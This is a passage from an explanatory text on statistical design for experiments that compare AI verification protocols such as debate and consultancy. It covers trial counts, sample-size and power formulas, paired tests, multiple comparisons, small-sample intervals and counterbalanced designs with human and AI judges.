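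Miller advises against removing the within-task variance by setting the AI judge's temperature to zero (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). In Miller's example, a model's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature zero, each rate becomes either 0 or 1, so the within-task variance disappears but the between-task variance rises to 1/4. An experiment with one trial per task is then exactly as precise as before, and repeating trials no longer improves the precision.

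Experiments support the argument. Ning and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but hardly changed the standard error of the comparison (the ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.14). *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from rewording the instructions to AI judges. Lowering the temperature to zero almost eliminated variation between repeated calls to Qwen3.6-27B, but variation due to wording rose nearly fivefold. Changing the temperature also changes the judge being tested, so it makes sense only if the judge will be used at that temperature.

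### The best number of trials when tasks cost money

If new tasks are free, one trial per task is best. But someone may have to write each false answer, check that it is false and pay an expert to confirm it. Let *T* be the cost of adding a task and *R* the cost of running both protocols on it once. An experiment then costs *n*(*T* + *mR*). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

(σ_b² + σ_w²/*m*)(*T* + *mR*) = σ_b²*T* + σ_w²*R* + *m*σ_b²*R* + σ_w²*T*/*m*.

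Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One grows with *m* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best *m* = √[(*T*/*R*) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)].

In the running example, σ_w²/σ_b² is 7.5. If a labelled task costs as much as 20 runs of both protocols, the best *m* is √(20 × 7.5), or about 12. If tasks are free, the formula gives zero, so in practice the best choice is one trial per task.

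The table shows the effect of other choices. Each pair of columns has a fixed budget, just enough for 500 tasks with one trial of each protocol.

| Trials of each protocol per task | Tasks, if tasks are free | Standard error (points) | Tasks, if a task costs 20 runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.6 | 500 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 250 | 2.8 | 477 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 3.2 | 420 | 1.5 |
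| 12 | 42 | 3.9 | 328 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 20 | 5.1 | 233 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 6.8 | 150 | 1.8 |

When tasks are expensive, running 5 to 25 trials per task gives a standard error within 10% of the minimum, so a rough pilot is good enough for choosing *m*. Running only one trial per task nearly doubles the standard error.

Actual prices can make tasks very expensive relative to trials. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts a human judgement at about $5 and an AI judge's verdict at one cent or less. If a label costs $5 and each protocol needs only a one-cent call, a task costs as much as 250 runs of both protocols, and the best *m* is about 43. Debates need several longer calls, so they cost more. If running both protocols once costs 25 cents, the ratio falls back to 20 and the best *m* to 12.

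Miller's rule is to add trials until σ_w²/*m* is much smaller than σ_b², which here takes well over 7.5 trials per task. Abbas and colleagues use the same rule. It is reasonable when no more tasks are available, but it doesn't account for the option of adding tasks. An experimenter who could add tasks freely but followed the rule and ran 25 trials on each would have a standard error of 5.1 points instead of 2.6.

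A repeat does not have to be a complete trial. The judge can read the same debate transcript several times, which is cheaper than holding new debates. If the experimenter holds *t* debates per task and has the judge read each one *r* times, the variance has three terms:

σ_b²/*n* + σ_t²/(*nt*) + σ_r²/(*ntr*),

where σ_t² is the variance between debates on the same task and σ_r² is the variance between readings of the same debate. Extra readings reduce only the last term.

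Ning and colleagues tested three such plans that used nearly the same number of tokens. For each question, their agent could repeat the whole search or just write another answer from the same documents. The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search. It was 1.18 with 298 questions and three searches per question, and 1.54 with 174 questions, two searches per question and five answers per search. The ranking was less clear when the plans were compared by dollar cost, partly because the provider charges less for input it has recently processed. In that comparison, the 174-question plan could not be distinguished from the 446-question plan.

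### When repeats are the right choice anyway

The calculation so far assumes that the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about a wider population of tasks. Sometimes the tasks in the experiment are the only ones that matter. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published. An AI developer might likewise have a fixed list of known attacks that a protocol must withstand. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, so σ_b²/*n* drops out and the variance is σ_w²/(*nm*). Since every task is already in the experiment, the only way to gain precision is to run more trials.

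NIST's report AI 800-3, published in February 2026, calls performance on the fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population *generalized accuracy*. The same distinction applies to soundness errors. Suppose an experiment runs both protocols 50 times on each of 100 false answers and finds a 3-point difference. With the variances of the running example, the 95% interval is ±1.5 points for those 100 answers but ±4.2 points for the population. The experimenter can conclude that B is sounder on this set, but not that it is sounder in general.

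An interval for a fixed set of tasks also requires some repeat trials, because a single verdict per task doesn't show how much verdicts vary within tasks. According to NIST's online summary, *New Report*, the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily large for benchmark accuracy.

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) show that repeating only some of the tasks can be enough. In their example, 880 coding tasks have five planned runs each, but the budget covers only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. Their method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then uses the number of tasks whose two results differ to bound how far the estimate could be from the score on all 4,400 runs. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the resulting intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs for 15 of 16 model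 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. The intervals apply only to the score on the planned runs of those tasks.

Repeated trials are also necessary when the experimenter wants the failure rate on each task, for instance to find out whether repeating a protocol would make it sounder. A few trials per task are enough to spot extreme cases. If the judge accepts most false answers in 11% of trials and a few in every trial, a false answer accepted in five out of five trials is almost certainly one of those few. Measuring a rate requires far more trials. If the judge accepts a particular false answer 20% of the time, ten trials estimate that rate with a standard error of 13 points, and reducing the error to 5 points requires 64 trials.

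*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* recommends concentrating repeats on the tasks where the judge's verdicts vary most, because one call is enough where the judge always gives the same answer. The experimenter still has to average within each task first, then weight all tasks equally. Otherwise the tasks with the most variable verdicts would dominate the result.

Averaging over trials can also measure the wrong quantity. Wang points out that a system that answers every question correctly 60% of the time can be right almost always if it takes a majority vote over many attempts. Similarly, a judge who accepts each false answer 30% of the time has an average soundness error of 30%, but a majority vote over many independent trials would reject nearly all false answers. If people will use the protocol with a vote, the experiment needs to measure the vote's error.

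### Mixed models and what they assume

NIST proposes analysing such data with generalized linear mixed models, which model all the individual verdicts together instead of averaging them by task. These models are common in other fields. For example, Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* shows how defence testers use a simple mixed model to allow for a system performing better on some days than on others. In an AI evaluation, the model would allow for differences between tasks instead of days.

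For a comparison of protocols, let *p* be the probability that the judge accepts false answer *i*, and let *x* be 0 under protocol A and 1 under protocol B. A suitable model is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α + β*x* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ*x*.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of acceptance, which has no upper or lower limit. The fixed effects are α, the log-odds for a typical task under A, and β, the typical effect of switching to B. The random effects *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ differ from task to task. *u*ᵢ is how much more easily false answer *i* fools the judge than usual, and *v*ᵢ is how much the effect of switching on that task differs from β. The software estimates how widely the random effects vary, and the analyst converts the result back into percentage points by averaging over tasks.

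Leaving out *v*ᵢ means assuming that B shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every task. If that is false, the calculation omits most of the between-task variance of the difference. With many trials per task, the interval will then be much too narrow for a claim about the wider population.

NIST tested mixed models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When the mixed models' assumptions held, their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The mixed models also separated the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both of two sets of reasoning questions, one about reading tables and the other about logical fallacies. Answers to the same question varied more on the fallacy set than on the table set, and scores varied less between questions,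 so an experimenter would gain more from repeated trials on the fallacy set.

Simple averages already assume that tasks are chosen at random, and the extra precision depends on further assumptions. Analysts usually assume that random effects follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale. A judge who always accepts the same fifth of false answers and always rejects the rest would violate this badly. The model also assumes that trials on the same task are independent once it has accounted for the task's own effect. If several verdicts come from one debate transcript, this is wrong unless analysts add a term for transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a framework for data with several levels, such as trials within questions and questions within subject areas.

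Jo and Wilson (2026) object more generally in *Position* that statistical models of test scores treat errors as random noise, while AI systems also make systematic errors that depend on the wording of a question, the system prompt or the temperature. Suppose one version of the instructions makes the judge more lenient in debates than in consultancies. If every trial uses those instructions, the shift affects the estimated difference on every task, and neither more tasks nor more trials will average it out. The experimenter can detect the shift only by also varying the instructions, which makes each version a unit to replicate.

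## How many tasks are needed to detect a difference in soundness

A designer usually starts with a difference worth detecting and works back to the number of tasks. Suppose protocol A has a soundness error of 20% and protocol B might lower it to 15%. Detecting that improvement takes about 903 false claims per protocol if each protocol gets its own tasks, or about 469 if both run on the same tasks and disagree on 15% of them. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below assume one trial of each protocol per task, independent tasks, 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level.

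### Separate tasks for each protocol

Let *a* and *b* be the true soundness errors of the two protocols. Each protocol needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

false claims. The square bracket is the variance of the difference between one verdict under A and one under B. The sum 1.96 + 0.84 is the number of standard errors that must separate the true difference from zero. An estimate counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all experiments would miss it, and the extra 0.84 raises the success rate from 50% to 80%. For 90% power, 0.84 becomes 1.28 and *n* grows by a third.

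For errors of 20% and 15%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875. Dividing by 0.05² gives 115, and multiplying by 2.8² (about 7.85) gives 903.

| Soundness error of A | Soundness error of B | False claims per protocol | Tasks per protocol if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 118 | 236 |
| 20% | 15% | 903 | 1,806 |
| 20% | 19% | 24,638 | 49,276 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 903 | 1,806 |
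| 2% | 1% | 2,316 | 4,632 |

A difference of one percentage point is much easier to detect when error rates are near zero, because verdicts vary less there. But halving an error rate gets harder to detect as the rate gets smaller. If protocol A has a small error rate *s* and protocol B has half that rate, detecting the difference takes roughly 47/*s* false claims per protocol, enough to produce about 47 false acceptances under A and 24 under B. Detecting a reduction from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 47,000 false claims per protocol.

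The last column is twice the one before it because only false claims count towards *n*. An AI system that writes its own answers and is right 90% of the time has to answer about 9,030 questions to produce 903 false claims. The experimenter could have fewer answers judged by discarding most of the true ones, but needs some of them to measure the completeness error, which requires a separate sample size calculated with the same formula.

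### The same tasks for both protocols

When both protocols are tested on the same false claims, each claim has one of four outcomes. In the running example, the judge might accept 10% of claims under both protocols, 10% under A only, 5% under B only and 75% under neither. A's error rate is then 20% and B's is 15%, and the protocols disagree on 15% of claims.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the claims on which the protocols disagree. If the protocols were equally sound, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either protocol. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Claims on which the protocols agree give no evidence about which is sounder, so *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats the number of disagreements as the effective sample size.

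Let *D* be the share of false claims on which the protocols disagree. The number of shared claims needed is

*n* = [1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − (*a* − *b*)²)]² / (*a* − *b*)².

With *D* = 15%, this formula gives 469 tasks, which would produce about 70 disagreements, split 47 to 23. A slightly simpler formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives 464.

| Disagreement rate | Accepted under A only | Accepted under B only | Shared false claims needed |
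|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 312 |
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 469 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 626 |
| 25% | 15% | 10% | 783 |
| 29% | 17% | 12% | 909 |

If the verdicts under A and B were independent, the protocols would disagree on 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 29% of claims. Each protocol would then need about as many trials in a paired design as with separate tasks. Pairing would still halve the labelling, because both protocols would use the same set of about 900 false claims. If the protocols tend to fail on different claims, disagreement can exceed 29%, and the paired design then needs more trials than the unpaired one.

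When language models answer the same benchmark questions, a paired analysis usually needs far fewer questions than an unpaired one. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of results and found that Miller's unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired calculation, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The ratio may differ for two verification protocols, so a designer can estimate the disagreement rate from a pilot or, to be safe, assume the protocols' results are independent.

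Another option is to keep adding tasks until the total number of disagreements reaches a planned figure, such as 70. This does not bias the test, because the total gives no hint of which protocol is ahead. (Stopping as soon as one protocol is significantly ahead does bias it.)

Counting disagreements also shows when an experiment is too small. With five disagreements, even a 5–0 split gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so the exact test cannot reach the 5% level. *Qistas* (2026), a procedure for testing language models for unfair treatment, calculates that nine disagreements give 80% power only if the true split is at least 91 to 9. For this reason, *Qistas* raised one test set from 30 pairs to 50. Even with 50 pairs, detecting a three-to-one split would take about 30 disagreements, or 60% of the pairs.

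Multiplying a power calculator's unpaired sample size by one minus the correlation between the paired results can give too small a sample. Kotawala tried this shortcut with five formulas and tools, and three gave about half the right number. In the running example, where the correlation is 0.49, the shortcut gives 230 false claims instead of the 469 needed. An experiment with 230 would detect the improvement only about half the time.

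The same arithmetic explains why barely significant results often fail to replicate. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. If the true difference were 0.46 points, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about half the time, and 80% power would require about twice as many questions.

Tasks that share a source or subject raise the requirement further, because the sample size must be multiplied by the design effect. For two models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a large multi-subject test, Kotawala's requirement rose from 432 questions to 13,621. The increase was this large because each subject had about 859 questions, even though the intraclass correlation of the differences within subjects was only 0.036. The correction applies to claims about subjects in general, and the test covered only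 14 of them.

### Does the gain differ between groups of tasks?

Suppose B is 5 points sounder than A overall, and the designer wants to know whether the gain is larger in mathematics than in history. This difference between gains is an interaction. If the overall gain from *n* tasks has variance σ²/*n*, and the tasks are split evenly between the two subjects, the gain in each subject has variance 2σ²/*n*. The difference between the two gains therefore has variance 4σ²/*n*. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about four times as many tasks as detecting a 5-point overall gain, or 1,876 shared false claims instead of 469.

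Interactions are often smaller than the overall gain. Gains of 7.5 points in mathematics and 2.5 in history differ by 5 points, but gains of 6.25 and 3.75, which have the same average, differ by only 2.5. Detecting that smaller difference would take about 7,500 claims. Unequal groups increase the number further. If one group holds only 10% of the tasks, detecting an interaction takes about 11 times as many tasks as detecting an overall gain of the same size, instead of four times as many.

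Researchers often test a protocol separately on claims from two subjects and report that it helps in one but not the other. With 469 claims split evenly between the subjects, each test has about 50% power to detect a 5-point gain. If the true gain is 5 points in both, about half of such experiments will find it significant in exactly one. To show that the gains differ, the experimenter has to test the difference between them directly.

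*Qistas* has a sensible rule for experiments too small to detect a difference in soundness. It tests hypotheses only on results pooled across subject areas. For individual areas, which have 30 to 40 pairs each, it reports intervals without hypothesis tests, and its software labels anything below 25 pairs "insufficient sample".

### Planning for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of five protocols takes ten tests. If all five were equally sound and the tests were independent, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The tests share tasks and protocols, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

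The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level equally among the tests. With ten tests, each has to be significant at 0.5%, and 1.96 in the formulas becomes 2.81. The required number of tasks grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Comparing 20% with 15% at 15% disagreement takes 469 shared false claims with one test, 626 with three, 796 with ten and 990 with forty.

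If the number of tasks is fixed, correcting for multiple comparisons lowers sensitivity. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 paired results, correcting for all 666 comparisons raises the minimum detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

Other corrections lose less power. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and progressively looser thresholds to the rest in ascending order, stopping at the first that fails. Shaffer's method also uses the fact that if A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both. The Romano–Wolf method resamples the data to allow for correlation between the tests. Arawjo tested these and other methods in simulations of small AI evaluations and recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more tasks and Shaffer for fewer. Shaffer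 is also safer if any protocol has fewer than five instances of its rarer verdict, which will be common when soundness errors are rare.

A designer can avoid most of the cost by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

Checking the results repeatedly as they arrive is another form of multiple testing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) handles this by setting very strict thresholds for early checks and keeping most of the 5% false-positive allowance for the last one. With 766 to 2,500 pairs per test, the study detected effects as small as 1.5 points. Kotawala also calculated that a test that stays valid however often the experimenter looks would require 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro.

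### Showing that a cheaper protocol is no less sound

Sometimes a new protocol is meant only to be cheaper to run, and the designer wants evidence that it isn't much less sound than the old one. The lack of a significant difference is not enough, because if the judge accepts 20 of 100 false claims under each of two protocols tested on separate tasks, the 95% interval for the difference is still ±11 percentage points.

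A non-inferiority test asks a more useful question. The designer states a margin in advance, say 5 points, and concludes that the cheaper protocol is no less sound by more than that margin if the whole 95% interval for the increase in error lies below it. If the two protocols really are equally sound, the number of shared false claims needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / margin².

With 15% disagreement, a 5-point margin and no true difference in soundness, the experiment needs 471 claims, about the same as for detecting a 5-point improvement. Halving the margin quadruples that number. The number also depends on the true difference, because a difference closer to the margin is harder to distinguish from it. If the cheaper protocol is 2 points worse, the difference is only 3 points from the margin, and the experiment needs 1,305 claims. If it is 1 point better, 327 claims are enough.

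The margin should depend on how much extra error the protocol's users can tolerate. Five points may be acceptable when the existing error is 20%, but not when it is 2%. If both protocols have 2% error and are tested on separate tasks, a 1-point margin requires 3,077 false claims per protocol. The choice of reference protocol also matters. If a developer replaces a protocol four times and compares each version only with the one before, a 5-point margin could let the error grow by nearly 20 points.

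Unlike an ordinary test, a non-inferiority test is easier to pass when the experiment is badly designed. For example, if the false claims are so obvious that any judge would reject them, every protocol will look equally sound. Including a protocol that ought to do worse, such as the judge answering alone, guards against this. If the experiment cannot distinguish that protocol from the others, it is poor evidence that the protocol that uses fewer resources is as sound.

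### Simulating the experiment in advance

The formulas assume one verdict per task and a simple comparison. With human judges, each person usually judges several claims, and people differ in how easily they are persuaded. The designer can instead simulate the experiment and count how often the analysis finds an effect built into the simulation.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, planned a large experiment this way. Participants answered quiz questions while a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or wrong answer in a live chat. This resembles consultancy, with the quiz taker as judge. The researchers wanted to know whether people complied more often with the AI. Their calculation went roughly as follows:

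1. They ran a pilot with 35 participants and five questions each, to get rough estimates of how often people answer correctly.
2. They assumed a true effect, in which persuasion by the AI raised compliance by 10% and persuasion by a human raised it by 5%.
3. They generated artificial results for an experiment of a given size and ran the planned analysis on them.
4. They did this 1,000 times. The share of simulated experiments in which the analysis detected the effect is the estimated power.
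5. They varied the design and repeated the process. Increasing the number of questions per participant to ten proved an efficient way to gain power.

The final plan called for 1,050 participants, 750 of them quiz takers, for 90% power. The assumed effect was about 0.27 standard deviations.

With a thousand simulations, an estimated power of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the assumptions matter much more than running additional simulations. The pilot produced at most 175 answers, and the final experiment drew on 54 questions, so the pilot's estimates for individual questions were very rough. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the average. They were right not to take the effect size from the pilot, because an estimate from 35 people could easily be twice the true effect, and a designer who believed it would recruit only a quarter of the participants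 needed.

The simulation also has to include whatever makes real results vary. For a verification experiment, each simulated judge needs a different leniency and each false claim a different difficulty. Effects can also change during a session. In the real experiment, Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, so a simulation with a constant effect would overstate the value of asking each person more questions.

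Researchers can also check the formulas by simulation. Kotawala took three real pairs of models, calculated the number of questions each comparison needed, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size for each pair. McNemar's test detected the difference in 79.6% to 82.7% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

### Small samples and rates near zero

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 tasks, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, a percentage called the interval's coverage.

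Low soundness errors make the problem worse. Suppose the true error is 5% and the experimenter tests 20 false claims. In 36% of such experiments, the judge will reject all 20. The estimated error and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate in only about 64% of experiments.

Better intervals don't calculate the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 of that rate's own standard errors. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly, with no normal approximation. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before the experiment, and updates it with the results. For no acceptances among 20 claims, the Wilson interval runs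 up to 16.1%, the exact one to 16.8% and the Bayesian one, with all rates equally plausible beforehand, to 16.1%. (The one-sided zero-failure bound is a little lower, at 13.9%.)

Arawjo compared the coverage of these methods in simulations with true rates from 2% to 98%. All the intervals below have 95% nominal coverage.

| Method for a single error rate | Average coverage | With 15 tasks | Worst case |
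|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap (resampling the tasks) | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 94.9% | 96.7% | 81.0% |

The normal approximation does worst with ten tasks and a true rate of 2%, as one would roughly expect, since 82% of such experiments contain no acceptances. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but the interval is wider on average than Wilson's. It is a good choice when a safety claim depends on the upper limit.

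Bowyer and colleagues report better results for Bayesian intervals than the table's worst case suggests. In their main simulations, they drew the true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees good coverage on average. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still had better coverage than the normal approximation. But the worst-case column is more relevant to a protocol with a very low soundness error, because such a protocol is not an average case.

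For paired comparisons, the normal approximation can fail even more badly. If two protocols agree on all 50 false claims, the estimated difference has a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the experiment proved them equally sound. The Bonett–Price interval avoids this by adding one imaginary disagreement in each direction, which gives ±5.3 percentage points. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage averaged 97.9% and was 91.7% at worst. Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method averaged 97.4% and was 89.0% at worst, while the ordinary bootstrap averaged 78.1% and was 1% at worst.

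Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, chooses among such methods automatically. For yes-or-no verdicts, it uses Wilson intervals for single rates and Bonett–Price intervals for paired differences. Its default test is the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the simulations, this test had 33% power, compared with 28% for the exact version, and its false-alarm rate averaged 1.9%. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

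When an AI model has decided which claims are false, evalstats can use a random sample of at least 15 human labels to estimate the model's bias and correct the results for it. This method is called prediction-powered inference. If the squared correlation between the model's scores and human scores is 0.4, the corrected results are about as precise as results from 1.5 times as many human labels alone.

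*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses hierarchical Bayesian models for experiments with fewer than 20 results per subject area. These models estimate all areas together and pull each area's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where data are scarce. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of false claims overall but none of the 15 in chemistry. If error rates typically vary between areas by about 9 percentage points, such a model would estimate the error rate in chemistry at about 11%, which is more believable than zero.

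The prior for how much areas differ partly determines how far the estimates move. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, the prior implies that an area with an average error of 20% would typically differ from the rest by only a few points. This prior did little harm with more than 1,000 answers in each area, but with 15 it would make nearly all areas look alike. Anyone using such a model for a small experiment should check whether the conclusions hold under a wider prior.

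Luettgau and colleagues say that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything together. The model pulls extreme estimates inwards, which reduces false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. Their rule for equivalence is riskier. Two systems count as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies within the wider one, which can happen just because one system has little data. If the judge accepts 2 of 10 false claims under one protocol and 400 of 1,000 under another, the protocols would count as equivalent, although the observed error rates are 20% and 40%. A Bayesian analyst can avoid this by stating a margin and calculating the probability that the difference lies within it.

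## When using the same tasks again helps and when it misleads

Labelled false claims are expensive, so experimenters have good reason to reuse them. They may run several protocols on the same claim, show it to the same judge twice, take several claims from one text, or test new versions of a protocol on one fixed set of claims. Running several protocols on the same claims usually makes the comparison between them more precise. The other kinds of reuse can bias the result or make the experiment look larger than it is, unless the design accounts for them.

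### Several protocols on the same task

Running every protocol on the same claims cancels differences in difficulty between claims. In the earlier example, this reduced the number of false claims needed from 903 per protocol to 469 shared by all protocols.

Reusing the same tasks across protocols works only if the judge starts afresh on each trial. With an AI judge, the experimenter opens a new conversation every time, switches off any memory feature and leaves the model's weights unchanged between trials. If the judge instead judges a debate and then a consultancy about the same claim in one conversation, the debate is still in its context when it reads the consultancy, so the second verdict depends partly on the first protocol.

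An AI judge with no memory can still favour an answer because of where it appears. Repeating the trial in the same order does not remove this bias, but swapping the order does. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones slightly more often when the experimenters swapped the order (62.5%) than when they only repeated the trial (60.9%), and both methods cost the same.

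### The same person judging a task twice

A person who judges the same claim under two protocols may remember it. Statisticians use the term "carry-over" for the effect of an earlier trial on a later one. Radiologists have studied the problem for decades because they often compare two kinds of image by asking the same doctors to read the same patients' scans twice.

Radiologists remember some of the scans they have seen, but imperfectly. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, showed 33 radiologists ten chest X-rays each and tested them again after a median of 35 hours. The radiologists said they remembered 50% of the patients they had seen before and 20% of those they had not seen. The repeats were follow-up X-rays of the same patients, so identical images might be easier to recognise. A judge who has spent ten minutes reading arguments about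 a claim will probably remember more than the radiologists did.

One remedy is to leave a long gap, called a washout, between the two readings. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite a study in which 50 days was enough to eliminate conscious memory of images. They reviewed 68 radiology experiments where memory could matter, and among those that reported a gap, the median was only 14 days.

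Another remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the judges start with protocol A and half with protocol B. Of the 68 experiments, 22 did this, while 15 showed every reader at least one condition in the same position. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* (2026) used both remedies. Six radiologists read 119 heart scans with and without a coloured overlay produced by AI. In the first session, one group had the overlay on the first half of the scans and the other group had it on the second half. The groups swapped after at least two weeks.

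Counterbalancing cancels carry-over only if the carry-over effect is the same in both directions. Suppose judges who see a false claim for the first time accept it 30% of the time after a consultancy and 15% after a debate. If a second viewing lowers both rates by 5 points, the counterbalanced averages are 27.5% and 12.5%, and the difference is still 15 points. But a judge who has already seen the debate may remember the flaw that the opponent exposed. If that lowers the consultancy rate on second viewings to 20%, while the debate rate stays at 15%, the averages are 25% and 15%. The difference is then 10 points, which underestimates debate's advantage by a third. Analysing only the first viewings avoids this bias but discards half the data.

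It is usually better not to show anyone the same claim twice. The simplest way to avoid this is between-subjects assignment, in which each judge uses only one protocol. Judges then can't be influenced by remembering a claim from another protocol, but a protocol whose judges happen to be stricter will look sounder.

A Latin square avoids both problems. The experimenter divides the judges at random into three groups and the tasks at random into three sets, and arranges the protocols so that each appears once in every row and every column:

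| | Task set 1 | Task set 2 | Task set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge group 1 | Consultancy | Debate | Judge alone |
| Judge group 2 | Debate | Judge alone | Consultancy |
| Judge group 3 | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |

Every judge uses all three protocols, every task appears under all three, and nobody sees a task twice. Suppose the true soundness errors are 30% for consultancy, 15% for debate and 25% for the judge alone. Group 1 is lenient and accepts 6 points more than average, while group 3 is strict and accepts 6 points fewer. Claims in set 1 are 3 points less likely than average to fool a judge, and those in set 3 are 3 points more likely. The expected acceptance rates are then:

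| | Task set 1 | Task set 2 | Task set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge group 1 | 33% (consultancy) | 21% (debate) | 34% (alone) |
| Judge group 2 | 12% (debate) | 25% (alone) | 33% (consultancy) |
| Judge group 3 | 16% (alone) | 24% (consultancy) | 12% (debate) |

The three consultancy cells average 30%, the three debate cells 15% and the other three 25%, so the square recovers the true rates. If group 1 had judged only consultancies and group 3 only debates, the measured difference between those protocols would have been 27 points instead of 15.

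Claims from the same text belong in the same task set, because otherwise a judge would see the text under two protocols. Every cell also needs true claims so that the experimenter can measure the completeness error. If every group works through the sets from left to right, judges who don't start with the "alone" trials always do them straight after the debates. If the debates have taught these judges to look for flaws, the "alone" condition will look better than it is. Mixing the protocols at random within each session solves this problem, as does adding three more groups with the protocols in reverse order.

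### Why more judges cannot make up for too few tasks

Having more people judge the same few claims adds verdicts without adding claims. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized language experiments in which psychologists tested many people on a short list of words and drew conclusions about words in general, although their analysis allowed only for differences between people. In 2014, Westfall, Kenny and Judd published methods for calculating the statistical power of experiments in which a sample of people respond to a sample of items. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), extended the methods to more designs.

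Take a counterbalanced experiment in which *J* judges each see all *n* false claims once, half under protocol A and half under B. Judd and colleagues' formula for this design can be written as

variance of the estimated difference = σ_J²/*J* + σ_b²/*n* + 4σ_e²/(*Jn*).

- σ_J² is how much B's advantage varies from judge to judge.
- σ_b² is how much it varies from claim to claim, as before.
- σ_e² is the variance left in a single verdict after allowing for the judge and the claim. It includes chance and any tendency of a particular judge to fall for a particular claim. The 4 appears because each protocol gets only half of the *Jn* verdicts.

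A judge's general leniency and a claim's general difficulty are missing from the formula because they affect both protocols equally.

More judges shrink the first and third terms but not the second. More claims shrink the second and third but not the first. The variance therefore has a floor when either number is fixed, and so the power has a ceiling. Suppose B's advantage typically varies by 10 points between judges (σ_J² = 0.01) and by 20 points between claims (σ_b² = 0.04), and σ_e² is 0.15. The approximate power to detect a true difference of 10 points is:

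| False claims | 10 judges | 40 judges | 160 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 26% | 32% | 35% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 56% | 61% |
| 80 | 56% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
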